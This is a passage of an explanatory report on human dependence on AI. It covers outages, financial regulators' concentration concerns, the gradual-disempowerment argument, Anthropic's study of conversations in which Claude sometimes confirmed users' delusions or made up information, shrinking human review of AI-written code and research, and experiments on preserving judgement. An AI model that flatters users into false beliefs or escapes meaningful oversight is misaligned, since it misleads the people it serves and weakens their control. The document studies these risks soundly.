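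Which users can keep working depends on what fails. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) records 78 minutes of errors across many Claude models, affecting the consumer app, the coding agent and the connection that businesses use to build Claude into their own software. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) records almost four and a half hours of problems. It lists conversations and two work products as affected, but not OpenAI's connection for businesses. At worst, the tracker rated each incident as one where some users reported problems, so many people probably noticed nothing.

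These records list the products that failed but not the work people could no longer do. Better evidence comes from Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023 after an order from the data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers there with programmers in other European countries. In an early version of their study, the output of Italian programmers fell by about half for two working days, then recovered as people looked for ways around the block. A later version with more programmers found instead that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks.

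Neither version suggests lasting harm, but ChatGPT was only four months old at the time and few firms had reorganised their work around it. An interruption today could do much more damage. If a bank kept only enough officers to handle the 5% of loan applications that its software couldn't decide, they could process only 5% of applications during an outage, even if they had lost none of their skill. An hour's outage would only delay the rest, but if the supplier withdrew the system for good, the bank would have to find another one or hire and train people.

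Developers sometimes withdraw systems that people rely on. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu of models. Users could still use ChatGPT, but not the model they were used to, and many complained. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

A company can also lose access to a working AI system for commercial reasons, such as when its supplier becomes a rival. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, which made a coding tool, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. Windsurf said it had less than a week's notice. Its users could still write code with other companies' models, and some could connect their own Anthropic accounts, but Windsurf had to look for Claude capacity elsewhere.

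A second supplier helps only if the two don't fail together. Suppose each of two AI services is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a cloud provider that both use, they are down together for more than four hours a year. When only one service fails, its users may also overload the other by rushing to it.

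Choosing a backup model also involves a compromise. A closely related model is likely to fit existing procedures but repeat the first model's mistakes. A very different one may catch some of those mistakes, but it could also reject a loan application that the usual model would have approved. An organisation needs to test the backup on its own cases before having to rely on it.

### What financial regulators want

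Financial regulators have paid particular attention to concentration because trouble at one bank can spread to others. The Bank of England conducted the survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) with the Financial Conduct Authority. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as most important, up from 35% in 2024, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of systems from outside suppliers, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. Most relied on contracts and suppliers' assurances instead.

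Supply is also concentrated, with the three largest cloud and computing providers accounting for 79% of the relationships firms reported, and the three largest suppliers of access to AI models for 54%. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that firms considered many of their cloud providers both critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested their plans for leaving one. Only 2% of firms reported AI agents with broad autonomy, so people might still be able to make most important decisions during an interruption. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the detailed findings come from only 105 firms and that changes in the respondents and questions make comparisons with 2024 uncertain.

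In October 2026, the FCA told firms to stress-test their AI systems, keep fallback options and understand their dependence on suppliers, including reliance on a single model (The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026)). According to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. American regulators were asking banks how they could shut down autonomous systems, which a bank can do only if it can operate without them.

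Fallback plans at individual banks can't remove the wider risk. The European Central Bank found that institutions can face shared risks even when they use AI for different tasks, and called for stronger oversight of critical providers (EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026)). A bank can also be exposed through its borrowers. If a retailer that owes it money depends on the same AI supplier, one failure could disrupt the bank's work and the retailer's income at the same time.

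Panda (2026), in *Common tech dependencies could amplify financial system risks*, reports a similar warning from Rohit Jain, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank of India. Jain said that a common supplier could pass errors as well as interruptions to many institutions at once.

Britain is bringing some suppliers under direct supervision. The Treasury has designated parts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as "critical third parties", and regulators were due to start overseeing them in July 2026. The list covers the main cloud providers but not OpenAI or Anthropic. As Wraight notes, banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans, and the new oversight is limited to resilience. It might make it less likely that several lenders lose access to the same AI model at once, but it isn't designed to detect whether that model has wrongly rejected the same applicant at each of them.

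## Can people lose control of decisions without choosing to give it up?

A bank that hands its loan decisions to an AI system chooses to do so, usually for reasons it can explain. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that many such choices, each reasonable by itself, could leave people with little influence over their economy, culture and government. This could happen without anyone choosing it or any AI system seizing power.

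### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour and judgement.
2. AI will remove much of that need by doing the same work better or more cheaply.
3. Competition rewards the firms and governments that delegate most, so those that hold back lose ground.
4. As institutions come to need people less, people's capacity to correct course shrinks.

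If most of a country's tax revenue came from the profits of AI companies instead of from wages, the government would lose less than it does now by neglecting schools or ignoring a strike. It could use that revenue to pay everyone a basic income, but people would then depend on the government far more than it depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because using the state to repair the economy makes it more important that the state keeps serving people's interests. Culture could lose a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruins its followers has tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it without followers.

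Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The researchers think the loss of influence could become permanent and might lead to human extinction.

### How well do the premises hold up?

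The best evidence that institutions serve people because they depend on them comes from "rentier states", which get much of their income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. But needing people's labour does not guarantee that a state will treat them well, as slave economies showed. States also serve people whose work they don't need, and most rich countries pay pensions to people who will never work again. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions may keep serving people even when the state depends on them less. Dependence is therefore one pressure among several.

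AI has not yet removed the need for human work. In the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, total employment kept growing even as young people in AI-exposed occupations fell behind. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, so a lasting fall would be a stronger sign than layoffs at particular firms. They also describe a scenario where wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, good wages today are weak evidence against the argument.

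Competition rewards careless delegation in some fields but not in others. In *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, Cao (2026) modelled buyers who can't easily tell whether a piece of work reflects years of human learning. They check only when the expected gain exceeds the cost of checking. When they stop checking, they pay the same for both kinds of work, and people who spent years learning can't compete with output that costs almost nothing to produce. Courts penalise lawyers for invented citations, which gives them a reason to keep checking, but academic reviewers face no such penalty. Cao cites an examination of 300 papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, which found at least 50 with made-up citations that three to five reviewers per paper had missed.

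A government can change what competition rewards within its borders, but it has much less power over rival countries. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the countries that delegate the most to AI will end up with the strongest economies and armies.

### Could people take control back?

People routinely delegate to doctors, pilots and civil servants without losing control of society, because they can replace the people they delegate to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore does not count dependence or temporary delegation alone as permanent disempowerment. People would also have to lose every realistic means of restoring their influence.

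One reply is that people may no longer have the skills to take the work back. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, modelled this with human capability *H* and the share of work delegated *D*, both between 0 and 1:

change in *H* = α(*H* + 0.01)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

Here α sets how fast people learn and β sets how fast they forget. People with almost no skill learn very slowly, and Park and colleagues conclude that even removing the AI could not restore a lost capability within any practical time.

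Park and colleagues' own equation implies a milder effect. If people stop delegating altogether, they need only a little over four times as long to get from no skill to half of full skill as from a quarter to half, because learning speeds up as skill returns. The evidence behind the model is also limited. They estimated how fast doctors lose skill from a single figure, the fall in detection at the Polish colonoscopy clinics, which may have had other causes.

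A stronger version of the reply is that people could relearn the work but would have little reason to. In the model, people delegate more whenever the AI is more capable than they are. A firm that took work back would get slower, worse results for years while its competitors did not. Delegation would then remain reversible in principle, but reversing it would become harder the longer people waited.

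Another objection is that owners and voters keep their legal authority. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses a corporate form for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could keep those rights while real power moved to automated processes. Australia's cabinet had full legal authority over Robodebt, but it approved the scheme based on a misleading proposal. A parliament that relied on AI to draft and explain every bill could often be in the same position. The law did eventually stop Robodebt, but it took more than four years.

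*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) accepts that laws would protect people if those laws still had force after people lost their bargaining power. In its model, an AI that no longer depends on people gains nothing by trading with them, which is a reason to doubt that the laws would keep their force. If a few people control the AI, everyone else's position depends on how much those few care about them. The paper describes control over chips and data centres as one way to keep some leverage. Both sides think binding laws would be enough, and they disagree mainly about what makes a law binding.

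AI may also give citizens more control. Dana, the tenant with the misread payslip, could show her refusal letter to a chatbot, find the mistake and have an appeal ready in minutes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that one party can gain control without another losing it. Citizens and governments could therefore both gain, though the paper also warns that several parties could lose control at once. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates to argue for people's interests.

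The chatbot helps Dana appeal, but the agency can use AI too. If the agency's software answers her appeal as quickly as the chatbot wrote it, she may have gained little. She also has to judge whether the chatbot is right. Nobody has measured whether AI has so far given citizens more influence or less.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, without meaningful opposition, whereas real people organise, strike and vote when they feel threatened. He is right that this makes the path to disaster look smoother than it would be, and new laws on human oversight are a sign of resistance. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken it. Jedlička also sees a danger in the expectation of powerful AI, which he thinks could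 itself cause severe social conflict.

### Handing over beliefs

People could also lose control of decisions by acquiring the beliefs behind them from an AI system. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, call this belief offloading and set three conditions for it:

- **Uptake:** the person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI suggested or how it framed the question.
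- **Formation:** she reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- **Integration:** the belief lasts, and goes on guiding her in other situations.

One example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a language model where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an expensive supermarket. She keeps shopping there and gradually comes to see herself as part of a "posh" crowd, although her own views might have led her to Aldi, a cheaper supermarket. If she had asked for a nearby shop with good prices and good products, she would have set the standard herself and delegated only the search, which would be ordinary cognitive offloading.

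Belief offloading also differs from cognitive surrender in that an offloaded belief stays with the person and may alter other beliefs connected to it. In cognitive surrender, someone can copy a chatbot's answer to a puzzle and forget it within the hour.

Meeting the three conditions is not necessarily bad. A person who learns from a chatbot that antibiotics don't work against viruses, and remembers it the next time she has a cold, meets all of them. People have also always taken beliefs from friends and newspapers. Guingrich and colleagues answer that an AI system generates views instead of just passing on somebody else's, and that most users rely on the same few chatbots. The second point seems the better reason for concern, since newspaper columnists also come up with views their readers would never have reached. One update to a popular model could move millions of people's beliefs in the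 same direction.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Its conditions would be hard to verify in ordinary life, because nobody knows what the newcomer would have believed without the chatbot. Researchers could test them by randomly giving some participants access to a chatbot and asking all participants about their beliefs and habits several weeks later.

### Signs of lost control in conversations with Claude

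In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, from 12 to 19 December 2025. About 60% of the conversations used the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers counted a person as disempowered if her beliefs about reality were inaccurate, her value judgements were not really her own, or her actions went against her values. Under this definition, losing a skill is disempowering only if she needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by her own values.

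A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these distortions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where the potential was at least moderate, it also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written.

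| What Claude might distort | What counted as severe | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions in different areas of life to Claude | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

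Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 severe cases a day. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some users asked the chatbot to write every word of their messages to a romantic partner, sent them and came back for the next one. A few later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

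In the most common kind of severe case, users typically arrived with a suspicion, such as that their family was spying on them, and Claude emphatically agreed. This was not quite belief offloading, because the suspicion was already theirs, though Claude's agreement may have turned it into a conviction.

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Some users appeared to have acted against their own values, often because they said they regretted it, and their conversations were rated lower than average. Ratings were higher than average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Training a model to win users' approval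 could therefore encourage these distortions.

In the same ratings data, potential distortions became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

These figures are rough. Opus 4.5's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a moderate case could still be rated severe. Small error rates also matter because severe cases are rare. If the system wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%. The figures could also be too low, because the first filter lost more than a tenth of the relevant conversations and the researchers saw each conversation in isolation. The results would not include someone who regretted Claude's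 advice a week later, or who mentioned their regret only to a friend.

Anthropic was also studying its own product, using its own models as judges and data that outsiders can't inspect, and it has a commercial interest in finding few serious cases. But the team had a reason to look hard for them, because two of its four members work outside Anthropic and helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers published their instructions for classifying conversations, so other developers could produce comparable figures for their own chatbots.

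### AI research and the limits of human review

Delegation seems to be moving fastest in AI development itself. By Anthropic's September 2026 measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, up from under 1% in February. The company used its own models to rate the work on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work. Nobody outside the company has confirmed these figures, and the models may misjudge how much people contributed in meetings or in their heads.

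Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work that Claude leads without understanding it. They quote an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, said he barely looks at raw code. These are individual remarks, but Bodkin and colleagues also found that, in leading open-source AI projects, human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code as output grew.

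*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides much more detailed evidence from an ordinary software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's completed code changes within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer nearly doubled by the tenth month, and by the end of the study the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI.

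The number of changes each reviewer handled also doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. A larger share of the human reviews were approvals without comment. Developers elsewhere described similar pressure in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), reporting fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help with reviewing were no less likely to struggle to keep up.

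Yet the quality of the code did not visibly suffer. The share of changes the company later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of later fixes. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the old reviews may never have caught much. Some faults may also not have surfaced yet, since a company reverses a change only after someone notices a problem. The developers chose when and how much to use AI, and the company was unusually keen on it, so other firms may see different results.

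Code review is also meant to teach colleagues how the code works, which these measures don't capture. If nobody reads a change before approving it, the company may end up with code that runs perfectly but that nobody there can explain. That matters more at an AI developer, where a hidden fault in an experiment could affect the next model and be hard to remove.

Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output will overwhelm reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts. If so, people at these companies can still judge most of the work and mainly lack the time, which a company could give them by slowing down. But they could come to lack the skill too, if newer staff learn with AI and, like the developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, end up worse at finding errors.

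Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a measure of how well its staff understand the work they approve. The closest measure is how often people intervene in an AI system's work, but an engineer who sends code back because a test failed counts the same as one who read the code and found the fault.

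## How can people keep their judgement while using AI?

Most proposed remedies restore some of the effort that an AI system saves, for instance by making people answer before they see the system's answer. This effort can help people catch the system's errors, and it can preserve their ability to work without the system. A remedy may do only one of these, and researchers have tested whether people catch errors far more often than how well they work unassisted.

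### Showing people how much they hand over

One experiment did find better unassisted performance without restricting what the AI would do. In August 2026, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues had 704 adults in the UK practise ten fraction problems and then solve six alone (*Designing Against Deskilling*, 2026). Most could use an assistant running the open model GPT-OSS-120B, which explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only on request. After each problem, some participants saw a short note on how they had used the assistant, how much practice that had left them, and what to notice about their own understanding. This is called metacognitive feedback because it concerns how people monitor and direct their own thinking. None of the notes included advice to ask for less help.

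Other participants earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no more than general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

| Group | Practice problems with a request for the full answer | Final problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 15% | 58% |
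| AI, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Feedback raised the share of final problems solved from about 60% to about 66%, averaged over the groups with and without points. The result passed the preregistered one-sided test. But the two-sided 95% interval for the odds of a correct answer runs from 0.98 to 2.33 times the odds without feedback, which just includes 1, or no effect.

There are other reasons for caution. People who got feedback did about as well as people who never had AI, but AI without feedback had not clearly harmed performance either. Feedback cut requests for full answers by only about half a problem per person, which seems too little extra practice to explain a gain of a third of a problem in the test. The feedback may have worked mainly by making people pay more attention, or part of the gain may be chance. The test came straight after the practice, so we don't know whether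 the gain would have lasted a week.

The points did not help. People who could earn them used the assistant less, but they still asked for the full answer on 63% of the problems where they used it. The points were worth no money, so stronger incentives might work better. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, payment combined with feedback helped people resist wrong advice.

The assistant's default may matter more than either. Fewer than 40% of people in the AI-only group ever asked for a full answer, whereas 61% of the AI group in Liu and colleagues' fractions experiment said they had mainly asked for answers. The two studies used different assistants and participants, so the comparison is only suggestive. But making people ask for the full answer is about the easiest remedy available, since it takes only one more line of typing.

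Users can also change their own habits. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that people who explained their own reasoning to an AI assistant while working on a game later did better without it, even after accounting for how often they had used the assistant. Some people who asked for solutions also did well later. These results are correlational, and the people who explained their reasoning may have understood the game better to begin with.

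### Setting goals before the AI writes

An interface can also make people plan before it produces anything. For *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) asked 297 American workers to write two business briefs with GPT-5.3. For the first, half used an interface that displayed fields for the message, the reader and the desired outcome, then options for the structure and the points to cover, before it wrote a draft. For the second, everyone used an ordinary chat window.

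The workers who had planned wrote slightly better briefs both times, scoring 0.09 points and then 0.07 points higher on a four-point scale when graded by GPT-5.4. Human graders found a much larger advantage of more than 0.4 points in a sample of 107 briefs, but they saw the original formatting, and the planned briefs had more headings. The workers who had planned also gave the AI clearer instructions for the second brief.

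These results don't show that they could write better alone, because everyone had GPT-5.3 for both briefs. The closest thing to an unassisted test was a survey three days later, in which 65% of those who had planned could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others. Only about half of the participants answered it. Remembering a topic is also very easy, and it measures engagement with the work more than skill at it.

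Planning made the first brief take 28 minutes instead of 16, and the workers who had to plan found the task more demanding and rated the AI as less helpful. Twelve extra minutes is a lot for a small improvement in one brief. But the second brief took both groups about 11 minutes, so if the habit of giving clear instructions lasts, an employer could use the planning screens as a short training exercise and then remove them. The experiment can't show whether the habit lasts, because workers completed both briefs in the same session.

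### Answering before looking

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested interfaces designed to keep people from quickly accepting an AI system's advice, an idea borrowed from checklists and enforced pauses in medicine and aviation. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

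When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time if they used one of the interrupting designs. Results for the three interrupting designs did not differ significantly, so they are not evidence that answering first works better than a short wait.

Overall accuracy barely changed, at 57% with an interruption and 56% without. Since people corrected more of the AI's mistakes when interrupted, they probably also rejected more of its good suggestions. If both effects stayed the same size, interrupting people would lower accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. That threshold is rough, because the loss on good suggestions is inferred from averages and could be due to chance. Still, it suggests that these designs work better with an AI that is often wrong.

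Later tests of similar designs have had mixed results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered logic and estimation questions, saw a language model's advice and answered again. Changes to the advice, such as adding a disclaimer or highlighting uncertain passages, made people follow wrong advice less often but generally did not make them better at judging when to rely on it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants in which three designs that interrupted users did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. Designers might therefore help users more by making answers easier to check than by delaying them.

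The effect of an interruption also depends on what it makes people think about. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plan for a piece of writing before judging the system's draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental effort, but participants preferred questions about what would happen if a step changed. Combining the two kinds of question seemed not to help and may have done harm.

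These experiments measured how people used advice, but not how well they performed later without it. The evidence on later performance comes from learners. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) cites a study in which a language model's explanations of mathematics problems raised later test scores most when students had tried the problems first. Kewenig and colleagues cite another in which students who had to come up with ideas before consulting a language model did no better at the time but gained the most on a later unassisted task. The case for answering first is therefore stronger for people who want to learn than for those who only want a correct decision.

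### Early or late help

Zhi, Kumar and Lee also tested when people should use AI. They asked 393 people to play a city council member deciding whether to accept a polluting company's settlement offer. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents of varying reliability and write an essay defending their decision. They had access to GPT-4o for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The essay score mainly counted valid arguments and references to the documents.

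| Access to GPT-4o | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled out of seven, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.8 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Last third | 1.9 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| None | 2.8 | 5.8 | 3.0 |

With 10 minutes, people did best if they had the AI from the start and worst if they got it only at the end. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. The effect of timing clearly depended on how long people had, but none of the differences in essay scores between individual 30-minute groups was large enough to rule out chance. People who had the AI throughout remembered significantly less of the documents without its help than people who never had it, but this does not show that they lost reasoning skill.

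In the 30-minute condition, nobody wrote a better essay because they had GPT-4o, but people who consulted it late wrote more balanced essays than people working alone, with about as many arguments. Eight of the 48 had argued only against the offer before consulting the AI, then added points in the offer's favour that also appeared in the AI's replies. People with time to spare therefore have good reason to form their own view first and then ask the AI what they have missed, though this doesn't apply to someone with a deadline in ten minutes.

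### What developers reward

Outside experiments, developers decide what an AI system does. While writing instructions for their assistant, Maier and colleagues noticed that the model tended to give complete answers even when nobody had asked for them. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of individual responses. A complete answer pleases the user immediately, while any harm to her skills appears weeks or months later, too late to affect her rating. Training on these ratings may therefore favour complete answers over responses that help users learn.

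The paper, by Google researchers, makes an argument and presents no new data, but the experiments on planning and questioning support one step in that argument, that people's approval can be a poor guide to what helps them. Workers rated the AI as less helpful when it led them to write better briefs, and Ghosh and colleagues' participants preferred the less effective questions. Approval was also a poor guide in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude. However, none of these studies varied how a model was trained, so they cannot show that training on approval makes users less skilled.

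Replacing approval with something better is difficult. Studies that follow people for months are expensive, their results arrive after developers have released the model, and many other things affect people's skills in the meantime. Denton and colleagues point to the systems that recommend videos and posts as a warning. Designers of those systems moved from counting clicks to measuring "long-term value", but mostly defined it as continued use, which can reflect dependence as easily as satisfaction.

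Making an AI teach its users can also be paternalistic. If someone only wants a tax form filled in, a developer that insists on giving her a lesson in tax puts its view of her interests above her own. Study modes, which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have, avoid this problem by letting users choose. They emphasise guiding questions over finished answers, like the hint-giving tutor that prevented the loss of exam marks in the Turkish mathematics trial.

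That trial is not enough to show that study modes work, because the researchers decided which students got the tutor, while a student in study mode can switch to an ordinary chat at any time. Maier and colleagues cite research in which students got round such restrictions, and other work in which withholding answers discouraged weaker students and made them more dependent on the system. In their own experiment, people with less confidence in their ability asked for full answers more often. The students who would gain most from a study mode may therefore be the least likely to keep it on. A useful evaluation would report how many students keep it on and how much those students learn.

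### Practice, training posts and drills

Employers can protect skills more directly by having people do some of the work without AI. If AI halves the time each task takes and staff do one task in ten unaided, the work takes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55 of the original time. The time saved falls from 50% to 45%, which seems a modest loss, though it grows as AI gets faster.

| AI cuts the time per task by | Saving if AI helps with everything | Saving with one task in ten unaided | Extra working time |
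|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 45% | 10% |
| 75% | 75% | 67.5% | 30% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 90% |

In the last row, people spend more than half of their total working time on the tenth of tasks they do without AI. An employer would do better to set a fixed number of practice cases than a fixed share, because a person probably keeps a skill by doing enough cases, regardless of how many the AI handles.

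Little research has measured how much work people need to do without AI to keep their skills. In Caosun and Aral's model, someone who does a tenth of her work unaided ends up with a tenth of her full skill. The airline pilots in Casner's study still flew fairly well by hand despite having little practice. At the Polish clinics, doctors did 47% of colonoscopies without AI in the months when their unassisted detection rate fell. If they were losing skill, even that much practice did not prevent it. One task in ten is therefore only a convenient figure for arithmetic.

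Practising without AI can also harm the people whose cases are used for practice. If AI raises the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma by 8.1 percentage points, switching it off for one colonoscopy in ten means that doctors find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per 1,000. Where the work allows, an employer can avoid this harm by hiding the AI's answer until the professional has recorded her own. For example, a loan officer could judge 20 files a month before seeing the system's recommendations. She would get practice, the applicants would still benefit from the system, and the bank would learn how well she does alone.

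The bank needs that information because output can look good while skill declines. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which productivity rose early on but expertise gradually eroded. Regular unassisted tests could reveal such a decline, but only with enough cases. A bank would need roughly 290 test files before and 290 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%. It could collect that many from a team of 20 but would struggle to do so from one officer.

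Beginners need different protection from experienced workers because they have no skill to maintain yet. A firm could reserve posts in which trainees do a set amount of ordinary work themselves, under an experienced colleague, even if AI would be cheaper. Suppose a trainee lawyer drafts 50 contracts a year by hand, at four hours each instead of one with AI. That takes an extra 150 hours, or about four working weeks. The experiments on learners give good reason to expect some benefit, but they were too short to show whether she needs 50 contracts or 500. They also don't imply that firms must keep AI out of training altogether, since a trainee could draft first and then ask it for criticism.

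A firm has little reason to pay for that month if a competitor may then hire the lawyer. Professional bodies and public funders are better placed to make sure this training happens, for example by requiring lawyers to handle a number of cases unaided before they get a licence, or by sharing the cost of training posts. Unlike a cap on the accuracy of AI, these measures would let everyone else use the best system available.

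Organisations also need to find out whether they could work through an outage. An office could switch its AI off for half a day each quarter, or two of about 250 working days a year. If AI had doubled its output, the drills would reduce the year's output by about 0.4%. The office would learn which tasks can wait, who can still do the rest and whether staff can reach the records without the AI. Two days a year is probably too little to maintain a difficult skill, so drills can't replace practice. A drill held on a quiet day, after everyone has prepared for it, will also make the office look readier than it is.

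### When is the friction worth it?

A good objection to most of these remedies is that they annoy people and slow them down. The workers in the planning experiment disliked the extra steps, and a company that adds them to its product may lose users to one that doesn't. In the meal experiment, people who liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so the most useful designs may be the hardest to sell. These remedies can also make the work worse, as happened when people had ten minutes to write an essay and could use the AI only for the last third.

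For much everyday use of AI, extra steps to protect one's judgement aren't worth the effort. A senior lawyer gains nothing from explaining her goals before the AI drafts a routine letter that she could easily write herself. The effort is worthwhile when people have time for it and need the skill, either to work without AI, as a student does in an exam, or to judge the AI's work. It can also be worthwhile for a single decision if a mistake would do far more harm than the delay, provided that the delay helps the person catch mistakes.

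Extra effort can feel worthwhile even when it doesn't help, so an employer that adds a compulsory pause or a set of questions should compare teams with and without it. The comparison should cover errors caught, good advice rejected, and how well people work without AI some months later. If none of these improves, staff complaints about the extra step are justified.
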